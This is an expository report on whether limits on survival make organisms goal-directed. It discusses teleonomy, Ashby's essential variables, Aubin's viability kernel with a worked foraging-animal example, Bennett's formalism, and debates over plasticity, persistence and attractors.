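# Staying alive as the first goal: how limits on survival make organisms goal-directed

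## The argument and the terms it uses

Biologists often describe organisms as though they had goals. They say, for example, that a swallow flies south to escape the cold, or that a plant in dry soil sends its roots deeper to reach water. Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists take such descriptions nearly literally and trace all of an organism's goals back to staying alive. In their view, an organism has this goal because its body and surroundings let it survive only if it behaves in certain ways. Natural selection builds the goal into the organism, and learning turns it into particular aims, such as finding a certain food.

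Bacteria are a useful example because they are simple. Some swim towards water with more oxygen. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted this movement among goal-directed processes, along with a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Yet a bacterium has no nervous system, and Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, call it debatable whether anything inside it represents its surroundings. In what sense, then, is it trying to reach the oxygen?

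When an organism swims to where it will thrive, the purpose may exist only in the mind of the human watching it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes this possibility seriously, partly because psychologists have found that people, from a young age, see intention and purpose in things that have none. Still, living things do seem to differ from inanimate ones. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, observes that a ball rolls wherever someone pushes it and does not come back by itself, and that a river running dry does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find a water hole. His explanation is that organisms that failed at such things died out, and the ones that remain have inherited a bias towards survival, growth and reproduction.

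### The five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An organism's body and its environment together fix which courses of behaviour it can survive. The others kill it.
2. Any organism that is still alive has, so far, behaved within those limits.
3. The limits therefore divide its behaviour into success and failure.
4. Staying within the limits is the organism's first goal. It has this goal without any designer and without any conscious intention.
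5. Learning adds narrower goals.

No standard text contains the argument in this form. Several authors have each argued for some parts of it, often while developing a theory of something else, such as cognition or consciousness, and they would not all accept one another's wording.

A bacterium that needs oxygen dies if it stays long in water with too little of it, so one that is alive today has not done so. Staying in livable water is therefore the bacterium's goal, whether or not anything in it represents oxygen or life, and it succeeds when it swims towards oxygen and fails when it swims away. The fifth step hardly applies here, since the bacterium inherits its tendency to swim towards oxygen. Narrower goals can therefore come from inheritance as well as from learning, and a full account has to include both.

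The first step is the safest, since nobody doubts that some behaviour is fatal. The limits are harder to state because they change with the animal's condition. For example, a trek that a well-watered animal survives will kill a parched one (see "How limits on survival divide behaviour into viable and fatal", which also covers the division in step 3).

Step 2 is close to a tautology. Anything that has not died has not yet done anything fatal, and much the same is true of a pebble that has not yet worn away. A survivor may also have been lucky, so its survival so far does not show that it will tend to stay within the limits next time. For it to have that tendency, some process must have made past survival affect how the organism is built now. Natural selection is the process usually proposed (see "How natural selection builds the limits into the organism").

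The words "success" and "failure" imply a standard, and step 3 does little to justify the one it uses. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, grant that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, but in the next sentence they write that "natural selection provides a notion of what ought to be", by eliminating whatever ought not. A critic can answer that selection only leaves a record of what did persist. Whether survival is good for the organism, or merely something that happens to it, is a separate problem (see "Whether staying alive is good for the organism, and whether it is felt").

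The argument depends mostly on step 4. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) opens with a computer experiment in which fifty populations of simulated creatures evolved for 60,000 generations. The experimenter had decided in advance that the creatures should catch blocks of some sizes, their "food", and avoid blocks of other sizes, their "danger", so survival in that world was a score set from outside. The paper then raises the question of whether our own world is also a game in which organisms score by surviving. If nobody outside our world has set such a score, step 4 needs some fact about the organism itself that makes survival its goal. Three sections examine whether there is such a fact: "When staying within limits counts as pursuing a goal", "How an organism maintains the conditions of its own existence" and "Whether the first goal is survival or reproduction".

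Survival is the first goal in the sense that an organism's other goals derive from it. The organism need not have survival in mind, and a hungry cheetah presumably gives it no thought. Bourrat and Barron remark that it is equally legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey and that its goal is to produce offspring, over different spans of time. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a bacterium's terminal goal, persisting long enough to replicate, from the instrumental goals that serve it, such as moving along chemical gradients and regulating its acidity and its salt and water balance. Step 5 covers how an organism acquires further goals within its own lifetime (see "How an organism can learn what keeps it alive" and "How bodily needs become particular wants").

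### Goals, purposes and functions

A system is *goal-directed* if it tends to reach or keep a certain state from different starting points and despite disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the example of the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent by making internal adjustments when something disturbs it. Philosophers disagree about whether this definition is sufficient, since a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and few people would say the marble has a goal.

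*Teleology* is the explanation of a thing by the end it serves. Aristotle called this end the "final cause" and counted it among the thing's causes. Kant held that the human mind cannot help viewing organisms as purposive, although nobody can know whether nature has purposes. Later biologists distrusted teleology because it seemed to make a future outcome the cause of a present event, and because it reminded them of theologians who had seen a creator's intentions in organs such as eyes and wings.

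Colin Pittendrigh complained in 1958 that this distrust led biologists to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He coined the word *teleonomy* so that they could describe a process as directed at an end without implying that the end causes the process. Mayr adopted the word and narrowed it to processes that run on an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one. Because the program exists before the process starts, the explanation doesn't require a future event to cause an earlier one. Mayr also defended the use of "to" in sentences like the one about the turtle. He argued that saying only that the wood thrush migrates "and thereby escapes" the northern winter leaves out why it migrates.

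The meaning of "teleonomy" varies between writers. Okasha thinks the term was originally meant to convey that organisms have an objective inner purposiveness, produced by evolution, even though evolution itself has no goal. Bourrat and Barron use it for acting *as if* one had a goal, as opposed to having one. In this report it means the apparent purposefulness of organisms, explained by evolution and not by a designer or by foresight. This definition leaves step 4 open, because someone can accept that bacteria are teleonomic and still deny that they have goals.

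The French biologist Jacques Monod gave the best-known statement of the underlying puzzle in *Chance and Necessity* (1970). He wrote that science starts from the postulate that the universe has no plan or intention. Yet he also held that every living thing is "endowed with a project or purpose", and that this is among the most basic facts about life. Both claims seem true, but they seem to contradict each other.

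Bourrat and Barron compare an organism, which can maintain itself and reproduce, with a soup of the same lipids, proteins and nucleotides, which can do neither. They turn this comparison into a thought experiment about how a thing would fare if it were isolated and moved elsewhere in its normal environment. A free-living cell would carry on, but a human gene moved at random within the nucleus would generally not replicate, because it depends on its exact place in a larger system. Passing this test makes a thing a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron choose not to settle whether a candidate *really* has goals, because that would require settling what it takes to represent a goal.

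Okasha reports that philosophers in the middle and later twentieth century gave goal-directedness as much attention as function, and often discussed the two together. Function now gets most of the attention. He attributes the change partly to the decline of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and partly to a belief that biologists talk constantly about functions but rarely about goals. He also cites Justin Garson's view that the leading definitions of goal-directedness were defective.

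A function is different from a goal, though the two are easy to confuse. A stag's antlers have a function, for example, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. Behaviour can have both, and they may differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can show using lamps. But the function of the movement, he argued, is to keep their oxygen supply constant, since that supply normally varies with sunlight. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology somewhat wrong and that the benefit is more likely something like escape from predators, but he accepts the main point that goal and function can be different things that merely occur together.

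This example is awkward for the survival argument because what the plankton's movement tracks differs from what keeps them alive. One could accept every claim about limits on survival and still say that the plankton's goal is steady light, and that survival explains why plankton with that goal exist.

### Fitness and constraint

*Fitness* is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Staying alive usually helps, but a sterile animal can live a long time and still have a fitness of zero. Many writers overlook this difference. Heylighen uses "fitness" to cover survival, growth and reproduction, and evolutionary biologists commonly speak of "survival and reproduction" as if it were a single overall goal. The biologist Derek Roff, whom Okasha quotes, called reproduction alone the "primary goal". Since the five steps concern staying alive, evidence that organisms behave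 so as to leave offspring does not automatically support them.

*Constraint* is easier to misread, because the argument uses it in two senses. An external constraint is a limit that the environment sets on which behaviour an organism can survive, such as the lack of oxygen in some of the bacterium's water. An internal constraint is a part of the organism that channels a process without being used up by it. The bacterium's membrane is one, since it controls what passes in and out. An enzyme is another, since it steers a chemical reaction and comes out of it intact.

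The two senses of "constraint" are connected. How much oxygen is too little depends on the chemistry of the cell, and a cell that strays into the wrong water will soon have no working membrane. But a fact about one kind of constraint does not establish a fact about the other. The fact that bad water kills bacteria, for example, does not show that any bacterium has an inner organisation that keeps it out of bad water. An argument from "constraints decide which organisms survive" to "constraints direct what organisms do" therefore needs a link between the two claims, and the main versions of the argument differ largely in that link.

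### Four versions

The cybernetic version relies on feedback. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed in 1943 that a system is goal-directed when it corrects its own deviations from a goal state. W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, treated a goal as keeping many interconnected variables within limits. In an organism these include the essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for it to live. This account makes clear what staying within limits involves, but feedback alone does not explain why those limits are the organism's target, and a thermostat has feedback too.

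Selectionists answer by pointing to an organism's ancestry. Heylighen argues that natural selection has equipped organisms with internal substitutes for itself, which he calls "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Bogdan (1994), in *Grounds for Cognition*, gives a related account with a different emphasis. Working backwards, he argues that organisms process information to guide themselves to goals, and that they have goals because their genes program them to maintain and replicate themselves. In his account, selection edits this genetic program but does not create it. Creatures that can model a situation in their minds later create new goals through desires and plans, which is one way to fill in step 5.

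The organisational version is based on how an organism works now. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a living system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because it is a network of processes that keeps remaking its own parts and dies if the remaking stops. On this view the goal comes from that activity, and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes it as "internally generated and maintained by the organism itself". Some defenders also require closure, meaning roughly that an organism's internal constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. A selectionist and an organisational theorist may agree about every living bacterium but disagree about a hypothetical one that had just assembled itself by chance, because it would be maintaining itself but would have no ancestors for selection to have worked on.

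Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, has developed the formal version, which comes nearest to covering all five steps in one notation. With Welsh and Ciaunica, he treats a policy as a constraint on what an organism does, picks out the policies that keep it fit, and describes learning as choosing policies that will continue to keep it fit in unfamiliar conditions. Their slogan is "death grounds meaning". In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) starts from the more general claim that any change in the state of the environment completes some tasks and not others. He calls this the "cosmic ought" from which goal-directed behaviour emerges, with natural selection as an example. Such changes also happen in a river, so the formalism must specify what an organism has that a river lacks.

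## How limits on survival divide behaviour into viable and fatal

Body temperature, one of Ashby's essential variables, has to stay between about 35 and 40 °C in a person, according to *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by Heylighen and C. Joslyn on the Principia Cybernetica Web. Blood sugar and oxygen intake are also essential variables, but hair length is not. Ashby pointed out that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one makes no real difference to him, whereas a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 soon kills him.

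Essential variables are closely linked, so when one goes badly wrong the others follow. If a rat's heart stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature sinks to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues. Ashby thought biologists could identify a species' essential variables without any prior theory of what life is, by disturbing many members of the species in many ways and watching what happened. After some disturbances the animal returns to its earlier condition, while after others it moves further and further away until it has become something very different. He admitted that this gives only a rough ranking of variables, not a clean division.

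Once the variables are known, survival can be described in terms of sets of states. *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 2* (2019) quotes a 1956 passage in which Ashby lists the states that correspond to a living mouse, then supposes that something happens to it, such as an encounter with a cat. If the mouse always survives, every state on the list leads to another state on the list. In a lecture on these ideas, the cognitive scientist Di Paolo (2006) called behaviour adaptive if it helps to keep the essential variables within viable limits. By this definition, shivering and walking into the sun can both be adaptive.

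The limits depend on the surroundings as well as the body. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient far below 35 °C for a heart operation and rewarm them afterwards, so the lower limit applies to people without such help. The limits also describe only a person's present state, so sorting behaviour into survivable and fatal kinds requires looking ahead. Someone who sets out across a frozen plateau in a shirt has a normal temperature for a while, but by the time it drops they may be too far from shelter to get back.

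### The viability kernel

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop a theory for this, called viability theory, in the 1970s. He had evolution in mind from the start. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) opens with the saying, credited to Democritus, that gave Monod's *Chance and Necessity* its title. Others have since applied the theory to lakes, ecosystems and the climate.

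A viability problem starts with a list of possible states, a list of possible actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of the two. It also needs a *constraint set*, K, which contains the acceptable states. For an organism, K would be all the states in which its essential variables are within their limits. Aubin (2011), in *Viability Theory*, defines the *viability kernel* as the set of starting states from which at least one course of events stays acceptable for ever. When time moves in steps, this is

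Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : for some sequence of actions u₀, u₁, u₂, …, all the later states x₁, x₂, x₃, … are also in K }.

A state is in the viability kernel if at least one course of action from it keeps the organism alive, even if others are fatal. A person standing at the edge of a cliff is in the kernel because they can walk away, although they can also step off.

Some acceptable states lie outside the kernel. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a robotics paper, points out that a machine can avoid failing immediately and still be bound to fail within a finite time. An animal in such a state is still alive, but nothing it does will save it. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) finds the same in a model of a lake and a neighbouring farm, where even the most severe controls cannot keep the system within its limits from some starting points.

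*Beyond Basins of Attraction* computes the kernel by starting with all the acceptable states and removing those from which every action leads straight to failure. The method then removes the states from which every action leads either to failure or to a state already removed. It repeats this step until there are no more states to remove, and the remaining states are the kernel.

### A foraging animal

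Suppose an animal lives on a straight track with food at one end. Its state consists of its distance from the food in steps (d, from 0 to 5) and its energy (e, from 1 to 4), which gives 24 states in which it is alive. Each turn it steps toward the food, steps away from it, or stays where it is, and each of these uses one unit of energy. If it ends the turn on the food, its energy goes back to 4, even if it arrived with none left. If it ends the turn anywhere else with no energy, it dies.

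Trimming takes four rounds:

1. An animal with one unit of energy that is two or more steps from the food dies next turn whatever it does. This removes four states.
2. With two units and three or more steps to go, every action leads to one of those four states. This removes three more.
3. With three units and four or five steps to go, the animal is in the same position one turn earlier. This removes two.
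4. With four units and five steps to go, it is doomed as well. This removes one.

A fifth round removes nothing, so 14 states are viable and 10 are doomed. A state is viable if d = 0 or e is at least d, meaning the animal is already on the food or has enough energy to walk there.

We can get the same answer more quickly by looking for a shelter, a place where the animal can stay alive indefinitely. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes ducklings that have to swim against a current unless they are in their nest, where they can stay forever without effort. Any state from which they can reach such a shelter is viable, because they can remain there. For the animal on the track, the food is a shelter. Everywhere else its energy only falls, so it dies within four turns if it never reaches the food. In this example, therefore, a state is viable exactly when the animal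 can reach the food from it.

The table lists the actions that keep the animal viable in each state. "Any" means all three actions do, and a dash means the animal is doomed.

| Energy | On food | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stay, away | any | any | toward, stay | toward | – |
| 3 | stay, away | any | toward, stay | toward | – | – |
| 2 | stay, away | toward, stay | toward | – | – | – |
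| 1 | stay | toward | – | – | – | – |

What the animal can afford to do depends on its spare energy, e minus d. With none to spare, it has to move toward the food at once. With one spare unit it can also wait a turn, and with two or more it can even walk away from the food. (An animal that starts on the food with one unit of energy has to stay there for a turn, but this happens only at the start, because ending a turn on the food restores its energy to 4.)

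So the limit determines the animal's behaviour near the edge of the viable region and mostly leaves it open elsewhere. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* reports the same pattern for continuous time, where every control is viable in the interior of the kernel and particular controls are needed only at the boundary. The animal on the track has slightly less freedom because it moves in whole steps, and a single step can carry it over the edge.

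Across the 14 viable states, the animal has 38 possible moves, and 26 of them keep it viable. Of the other 12, three kill it immediately. The remaining nine leave it alive for one to three more turns, but no later move can save it.

### Bennett's version

Bennett's formalism divides behaviour in a similar way, but it starts from the organism's body. Bennett calls any set of states of the environment a *program*. For example, "the animal is two steps from the food" is the set of all states in which that is so. A program is true when the environment is in one of its states, and Bennett also calls a program that is currently true a *fact*.

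A body is a finite collection of such programs, called its *vocabulary*. Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that the vocabulary is finite because a bounded system in space contains only a finite amount of information. Bennett and colleagues add that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because if they did, they would be the same body. A *statement* is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A *completion* of a statement contains everything in it and possibly more, and E_x is the set of all completions of a statement x.

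A *task* is then a pair of sets, I and O. For an organism's fit behaviour, I holds the inputs from which it is possible to remain fit and O holds the outputs in which it does remain fit. The outputs in O are a subset of E_I, which is everything the body could possibly do given those inputs. A *policy*, π, is a statement that narrows down the outputs, and it is correct if

O = E_I ∩ E_π.

That is, a completion of the inputs is fit exactly when it also completes π. Each symbol has a concrete meaning in the case of the foraging animal, if "fit" means only "viable" and does not refer to offspring.

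| Symbol | In the foraging example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Thirteen programs: six for distance, four for energy, three for actions |
| I | The 14 viable states, each described by a distance and an energy |
| E_I | The 38 combinations of a viable state and a possible action |
| O | The 26 combinations that keep the animal viable |
| π | One or more programs that all 26 correct outputs share and that no incorrect output contains in full |

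Every statement is technically a completion of itself, but the table counts only outputs that describe the whole turn, including the action.

For a first, smaller task, let I contain only the four states in which the animal is away from the food and has no energy to spare. Each state allows three actions, so E_I has 12 outputs. The four correct outputs are those in which the animal moves toward the food. Let π be the single program "moves toward the food". E_π contains every statement that includes this program. It overlaps with E_I in exactly the four correct outputs, so π is a correct policy.

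In the full task, no correct policy exists with this vocabulary. To be correct, π would have to be part of all 26 correct outputs, but those outputs have none of the thirteen programs in common. The animal walks toward the food in some of them, stays put in others and walks away in the rest. The body needs a fourteenth program, such as "after this turn the animal is on the food or has enough energy to reach it", which is part of all 26 correct outputs and none of the 12 incorrect ones. In a real animal, this program might correspond to an internal signal that compares energy reserves with the distance to the food.

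In viability theory, the viability kernel exists whether or not anything in the animal registers it, whereas Bennett's correct policy exists only if the body can express the line between viable and fatal behaviour. His definition therefore partly connects an external constraint with an internal one. But it states only what the body would need, without showing that any body has it. Whether an organism's body does depends on its evolution and on what it learns ("How an organism can learn what keeps it alive" covers Bennett's theory of learning).

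The equation is also stricter than the explanation that accompanies it. Bennett and colleagues describe a correct policy as one that limits the body to *only* correct outputs. By that description, an animal that always walks straight to the food and stays there has a correct policy, because it will live for ever. But its policy allows only 14 of the 26 correct outputs, and the equation requires a policy to permit every survivable output, including pointless walks. The looser reading seems more sensible for an account of what keeps an organism alive, since nobody would say that an animal behaves incorrectly by never taking a risk.

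### Whether it is empty to say that survivors behaved viably

Step 2 of the argument, that any organism still alive has so far behaved within the limits, is close to a tautology. Bennett and colleagues treat survival similarly. They quote the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's line "I survive therefore my model is viable" and call the history of a living organism an "ostensive definition" of fit behaviour, meaning a definition by example.

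The statement is a tautology if behaving within the limits means having stayed within K so far, because every living animal has done so by definition. It is false if the phrase means having stayed within the viability kernel. For example, an animal might be three steps from food with three units of energy and stand still for a turn. It is still alive, with two units left, but standing still was a fatal mistake because it can no longer reach the food. Its history so far is therefore a poor example of fit behaviour. Step 2 holds only on the first reading, which is uninformative.

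A bad rule can still produce a record without mistakes. Suppose an animal one step from food, with its energy at 4, never moves. Its first three turns are viable, because at the end of each it could still reach the food. On the fourth turn it starves. Bennett's definitions explicitly allow an incorrect policy to produce a correct output.

A defender of the argument can reply that the tautology is only a template, and that a particular set of limits turns it into a claim that could be false. "A bridge that is still standing has not carried more than it can bear" is true of any bridge, but "this bridge collapses under more than ten tonnes" can be tested, and an engineer can work out the figure from the steel without waiting for the bridge to fall. The limits in the foraging example imply that an animal four steps from food with three units of energy will die whatever it does. A biologist could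 measure the energy used per step and the size of the reserves separately, then predict which animals will die. If animals kept returning alive from five steps away, the biologist would have to conclude that walking uses less energy than it seemed, or that there is more food somewhere along the track. Ashby's experiments also fit this reply, as long as the biologist finds the limits with one group of animals and tests them on another.

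I think this reply succeeds, but it concerns particular limits, and Ashby made a more general claim. He held that all isolated state-determined systems (those whose present state fixes what they do next) move towards states of equilibrium that are exceptionally resistant to change. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* speculates, in a similar spirit, that physical changes which destroy some structures and preserve others lead to self-preserving behaviour. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* objects that Ashby's claim is overstated, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling down. These counterexamples show that the general principle has content, but also that it is false as Ashby stated it.

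The reply does not address the problem of lucky survivors. If 900 animals are each one step from food with one unit of energy, and all choose among the three actions at random, about 300 will step toward the food and the rest will die. Every survivor's record will show it heading for food, as though it had been trying to stay alive. But if the 300 were put back in the same position, only about 100 would step toward the food again. The limit has filtered the animals without changing how any of them choose, which is why the argument also needs natural selection.

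### Ruling out and picking out

A limit rules out actions that would kill the animal, whereas a goal seems to favour one outcome over others. In some situations this distinction makes no practical difference. When an animal is three steps from food and has three units of energy, only one action keeps it alive, so an observer who knew only the limits could predict what a surviving animal would do next.

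When an animal has energy to spare, an observer cannot predict its behaviour from the survival limit alone. One animal might stay on the food, while another keeps walking two steps away and two steps back, returning each time with no energy left. The limit allows both behaviours, and both animals survive indefinitely, though an observer might say that the first wants to rest and the second wants to explore. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) notes that in practice, someone who knows the kernel still has to select suitable controls at each time step.

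Aubin's own work suggests, in answer to the objection, that limits can produce quite specific behaviour when combined with a simple habit he called inertia. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) describes inertia as keeping the controls constant until viability is at stake, and then changing them as slowly as possible. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Inertia Functions, Viability Oscillators and Hysteresis*, connect the idea with "punctuated equilibrium", the theory that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Aubin (2007), in *Ockham's razor*, showed that viability and inertia constraints are enough to produce regular cycles, without an equation with a cycle built into it.

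The foraging animal can do this too. Suppose it keeps walking in one direction and turns round only when it reaches the end of the track or when another step would doom it. It leaves the food with 4 units of energy and has 3 after one step and 2 after two. A third step would leave it three steps from the food with only one unit, so it turns back, reaches the food with none, eats, and sets off again. It repeats this four-turn cycle for ever, although it has no rule for going two steps and returning.

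This is a good answer to the claim that limits can never explain anything specific, but the explanation also depends on the animal's habit of walking. An animal with a different habit would behave differently under the same limit, and the limit does not explain why this animal has the habit it does. Some particular aims may therefore come from how the organism is built or from its past, with survival only setting the bounds.

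Cyberneticists also reply that a goal need not be a single outcome. In the Principia Cybernetica Web entry, a goal can be a subset of acceptable states defined by the essential variables. By that standard, "remain in one of the 14 viable states" is a goal, and the sitter and the walker share it, though they spend their time differently. A ball in a bowl also stays within a set of states, however, so doing so may not be enough for having a goal (see "When staying within limits counts as pursuing a goal").

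A goal of this kind gives a doomed animal nothing to aim at. When the animal is five steps from food with four units of energy, every action is equally useless, because it has four turns left whatever it does. A real animal in that position would presumably still head for the food, and it would be right to if there was any chance of finding something on the way. The entry also mentions a graded version, in which some states are better than others, and this would handle the case. But besides the division between viable and fatal, that version needs a scale and a reason why the organism's behaviour should follow it.

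### Who chooses the variables and the time span

When people use viability theory to manage a lake or an ecosystem, they decide what is acceptable. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) therefore defines the viability kernel relative to an "acceptable set", and a different set would give a different kernel. If a biologist has to make the same kind of choice for an organism, the resulting goal might belong to the biologist rather than the organism.

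For many variables this worry seems exaggerated. Ashby's experiments would show that a systolic blood pressure of 30 is fatal, whatever the experimenter believed. The choice of which variables to include in the model is freer and partly a matter of convenience, but the facts still restrict which choices give the right answer. If a predator visits the food every third turn, staying there is no longer safe, and the 14 viable states have to be worked out again. Leaving the predator out is then a mistake about the animal's world, which other biologists can point out.

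Bennett's definition of a task accepts almost any set of outputs as correct, and Bennett and colleagues remark that a task could also describe a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The foraging animal's 38 outputs have 2³⁸ subsets, or about 275 billion. One subset consists of the 12 moves that lead to the animal's death, and formally it could serve as O just as well as the 26 moves that keep the animal viable. Something outside the notation has to single out survival. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* identifies this as the environment, which makes "only one sort of value judgement (existence or non-existence)". But a pebble that has not yet worn away passes the same test, so calling the test a value judgement assumes what the argument needs to show.

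How far ahead one looks matters even in the small example. The animal can survive one more turn from 20 of the 24 states, two from 17, three from 15, and four or any greater number from 14. Bennett's definition of fit outputs does not state how far ahead to look. If "remains fit" means being alive at the end of the turn, there are 20 inputs with 53 possible outputs, of which 50 are correct. If it means being able to survive indefinitely, there are 14 inputs with 38 possible outputs, of which 26 are correct. The first reading therefore excludes only three of the 53 outputs, and it counts as correct those that keep the animal alive for the turn but make its later death unavoidable.

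Real animals die of old age, so if a viable state must allow an animal to survive for ever, no state of a mouse is viable and the kernel is empty. *The method of characteristics revisited* shows that when nothing can stay within a closed and bounded constraint set for ever, there is still a longest possible stay. It calls the states that allow this stay the "viability core". Suppose the foraging animal dies after 100 turns however well it eats. Its states still differ in how long they allow it to live. A newborn in one of the 14 formerly viable states can live for 100 turns, while a newborn in any of the other ten can live for at most four.

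But it fades as the animal ages. With three turns left to live and four units of energy, the animal can go anywhere on the track without shortening its life. If staying alive were its only goal, nothing it did in those last three turns could count as success or failure.

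## When staying within limits counts as pursuing a goal

Like the marble in its bowl, a granite boulder is lifeless and stays within limits. It can outlast thousands of generations of animals, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal either. So if survival is an organism's goal, as step 4 of the argument claims, the organism needs something that the marble and the boulder lack.

Philosophers have argued mostly about the marble in a bowl, because it rolls back if someone flicks it away, which looks more purposeful than lying still. Definitions that fit goal-directed things also tend to fit things that merely settle down, such as marbles and pendulums. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. If marbles counted as having goals, so would nearly everything else that settles, and Nagel himself admitted that this would make the concept superfluous.

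### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel splits goal-directedness into two properties. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach an end state by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence* is the ability to make up for disturbances. A boulder can last a long time without being persistent in this sense, because it does nothing to get back up the hill after someone rolls it down.

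His example of the water in blood shows both. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If a mammal drinks or sweats a lot, the kidneys and muscles change how fast they work, and the amount of water returns to its usual level, whether it was too high or too low.

Unfortunately for Nagel, the marble has both properties too:

| System | Plasticity | Persistence | What does the correcting |
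|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Reaches the bottom from any point on the side | Rolls back after a push, unless it goes over the rim | Gravity and the slope of the bowl |
| Room with a thermostat | Reaches 20 °C from 15 °C or 25 °C, given a heater and a cooler | Returns to 20 °C after someone opens a window | A sensor that switches the heater and cooler |
| Bacterium near food | Finds the food from many starting points | Resumes its approach after a current carries it off | Receptors that prolong a swim when the concentration rises |

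Nagel tried to exclude the marble in the bowl by requiring that a goal-directed system's variables be able to vary independently. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. But the marble's position in the bowl always fixes the force that pulls it back.

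Bedau considers six versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each. If the system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because air temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum and magnet, but it also excludes the regulation of water in the blood, since the kidneys and muscles each respond to the water level and not to each other. Requiring the correction to depend on how the system is built fails to exclude a marble in a bowl, because smashing the bowl stops the marble from returning, just as disconnecting an engine's governor stops the engine from holding its speed.

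The last version says that the chain of causes must not be too simple or direct. Bedau replies by imagining a pendulum with more and more gadgets attached, until the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature around its rubber band. The pendulum still isn't pursuing a goal, however complicated the chain of causes becomes. I find this convincing as an argument against using complexity as the test. Bedau concludes that what's missing is value, meaning that the behaviour has to be good for something or someone (see "Whether staying alive is good for the organism, and whether it is felt").

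But most of his counterexamples, such as a marble or a pendulum that has come to rest, need no energy to stay as they are, whereas a mammal needs energy to keep its blood at 90 per cent water. None of the six conditions covers this difference.

Bedau also objects that Nagel's two tests can miss a malfunction. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its sensor reads five degrees too low, so it holds the room at 25 °C. The room returns to 25 °C after being warmed or cooled, so by Nagel's tests 25 °C is the goal and the thermostat is working perfectly. To call it faulty, we need a standard that doesn't come from its behaviour. The same is true of an animal whose body reliably settles into an unhealthy state.

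### Goals as attractors far from equilibrium

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen proposes that a goal is an attractor far from equilibrium. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves into from anywhere nearby and then stays in. The starting points that lead there make up its *basin of attraction*. Here, a system is at *equilibrium* when no energy or matter is flowing through it and it will stay as it is if left alone. A system can hold an attractor far from equilibrium only while energy or matter keeps flowing through it. Heylighen argues that the system automatically compensates for disturbances while it is within the basin, and that this explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback without any foresight.

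Heylighen's proposal excludes the resting marble, the pendulum and the boulder. It also excludes death, which Nagel's tests of plasticity and persistence seem to count as the goal of a mouse. Every mouse eventually dies, from any starting point and by many routes, and attempts to prevent death only delay it. Heylighen's proposal rules death out because a dead mouse is on its way to equilibrium.

Unlike a set of viable states, the proposal also describes what an organism tends to do. In the foraging example, an animal that always walks to the food and stays there will reach it from all 14 viable states, so all 14 are in its basin of attraction. An animal that never moves survives only if it starts in one of the four states where it is already on the food. Both animals face the same limits on survival, but only the first has much of a tendency to stay within them.

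Animals die of old age, so their living states can be an attractor only over a limited period, and someone has to choose that period.

More seriously, too many things still qualify as goal-directed. A hurricane runs on energy that flows from warm ocean to cold air, and it can keep its shape for days. A candle flame also needs a constant supply of fuel (see "How an organism maintains the conditions of its own existence"). Heylighen requires the attractor to have enough resilience, so he could reply that a hurricane copes with few kinds of disturbance. But then a hurricane differs from a bacterium only in degree.

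He thinks that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that these were the first goal-directed systems. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, develop this idea with a mathematical theory of when a reaction network can maintain itself. They use it because earlier models of the origin of life rely on sets of molecules that speed up one another's production, and these sets tend to be too unstable and too dependent on their surroundings. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, locate the difference in how self-organising processes are linked. They argue that one such process on its own tends to bring about its own end, but two or more can be linked so that each holds back this tendency in the others.

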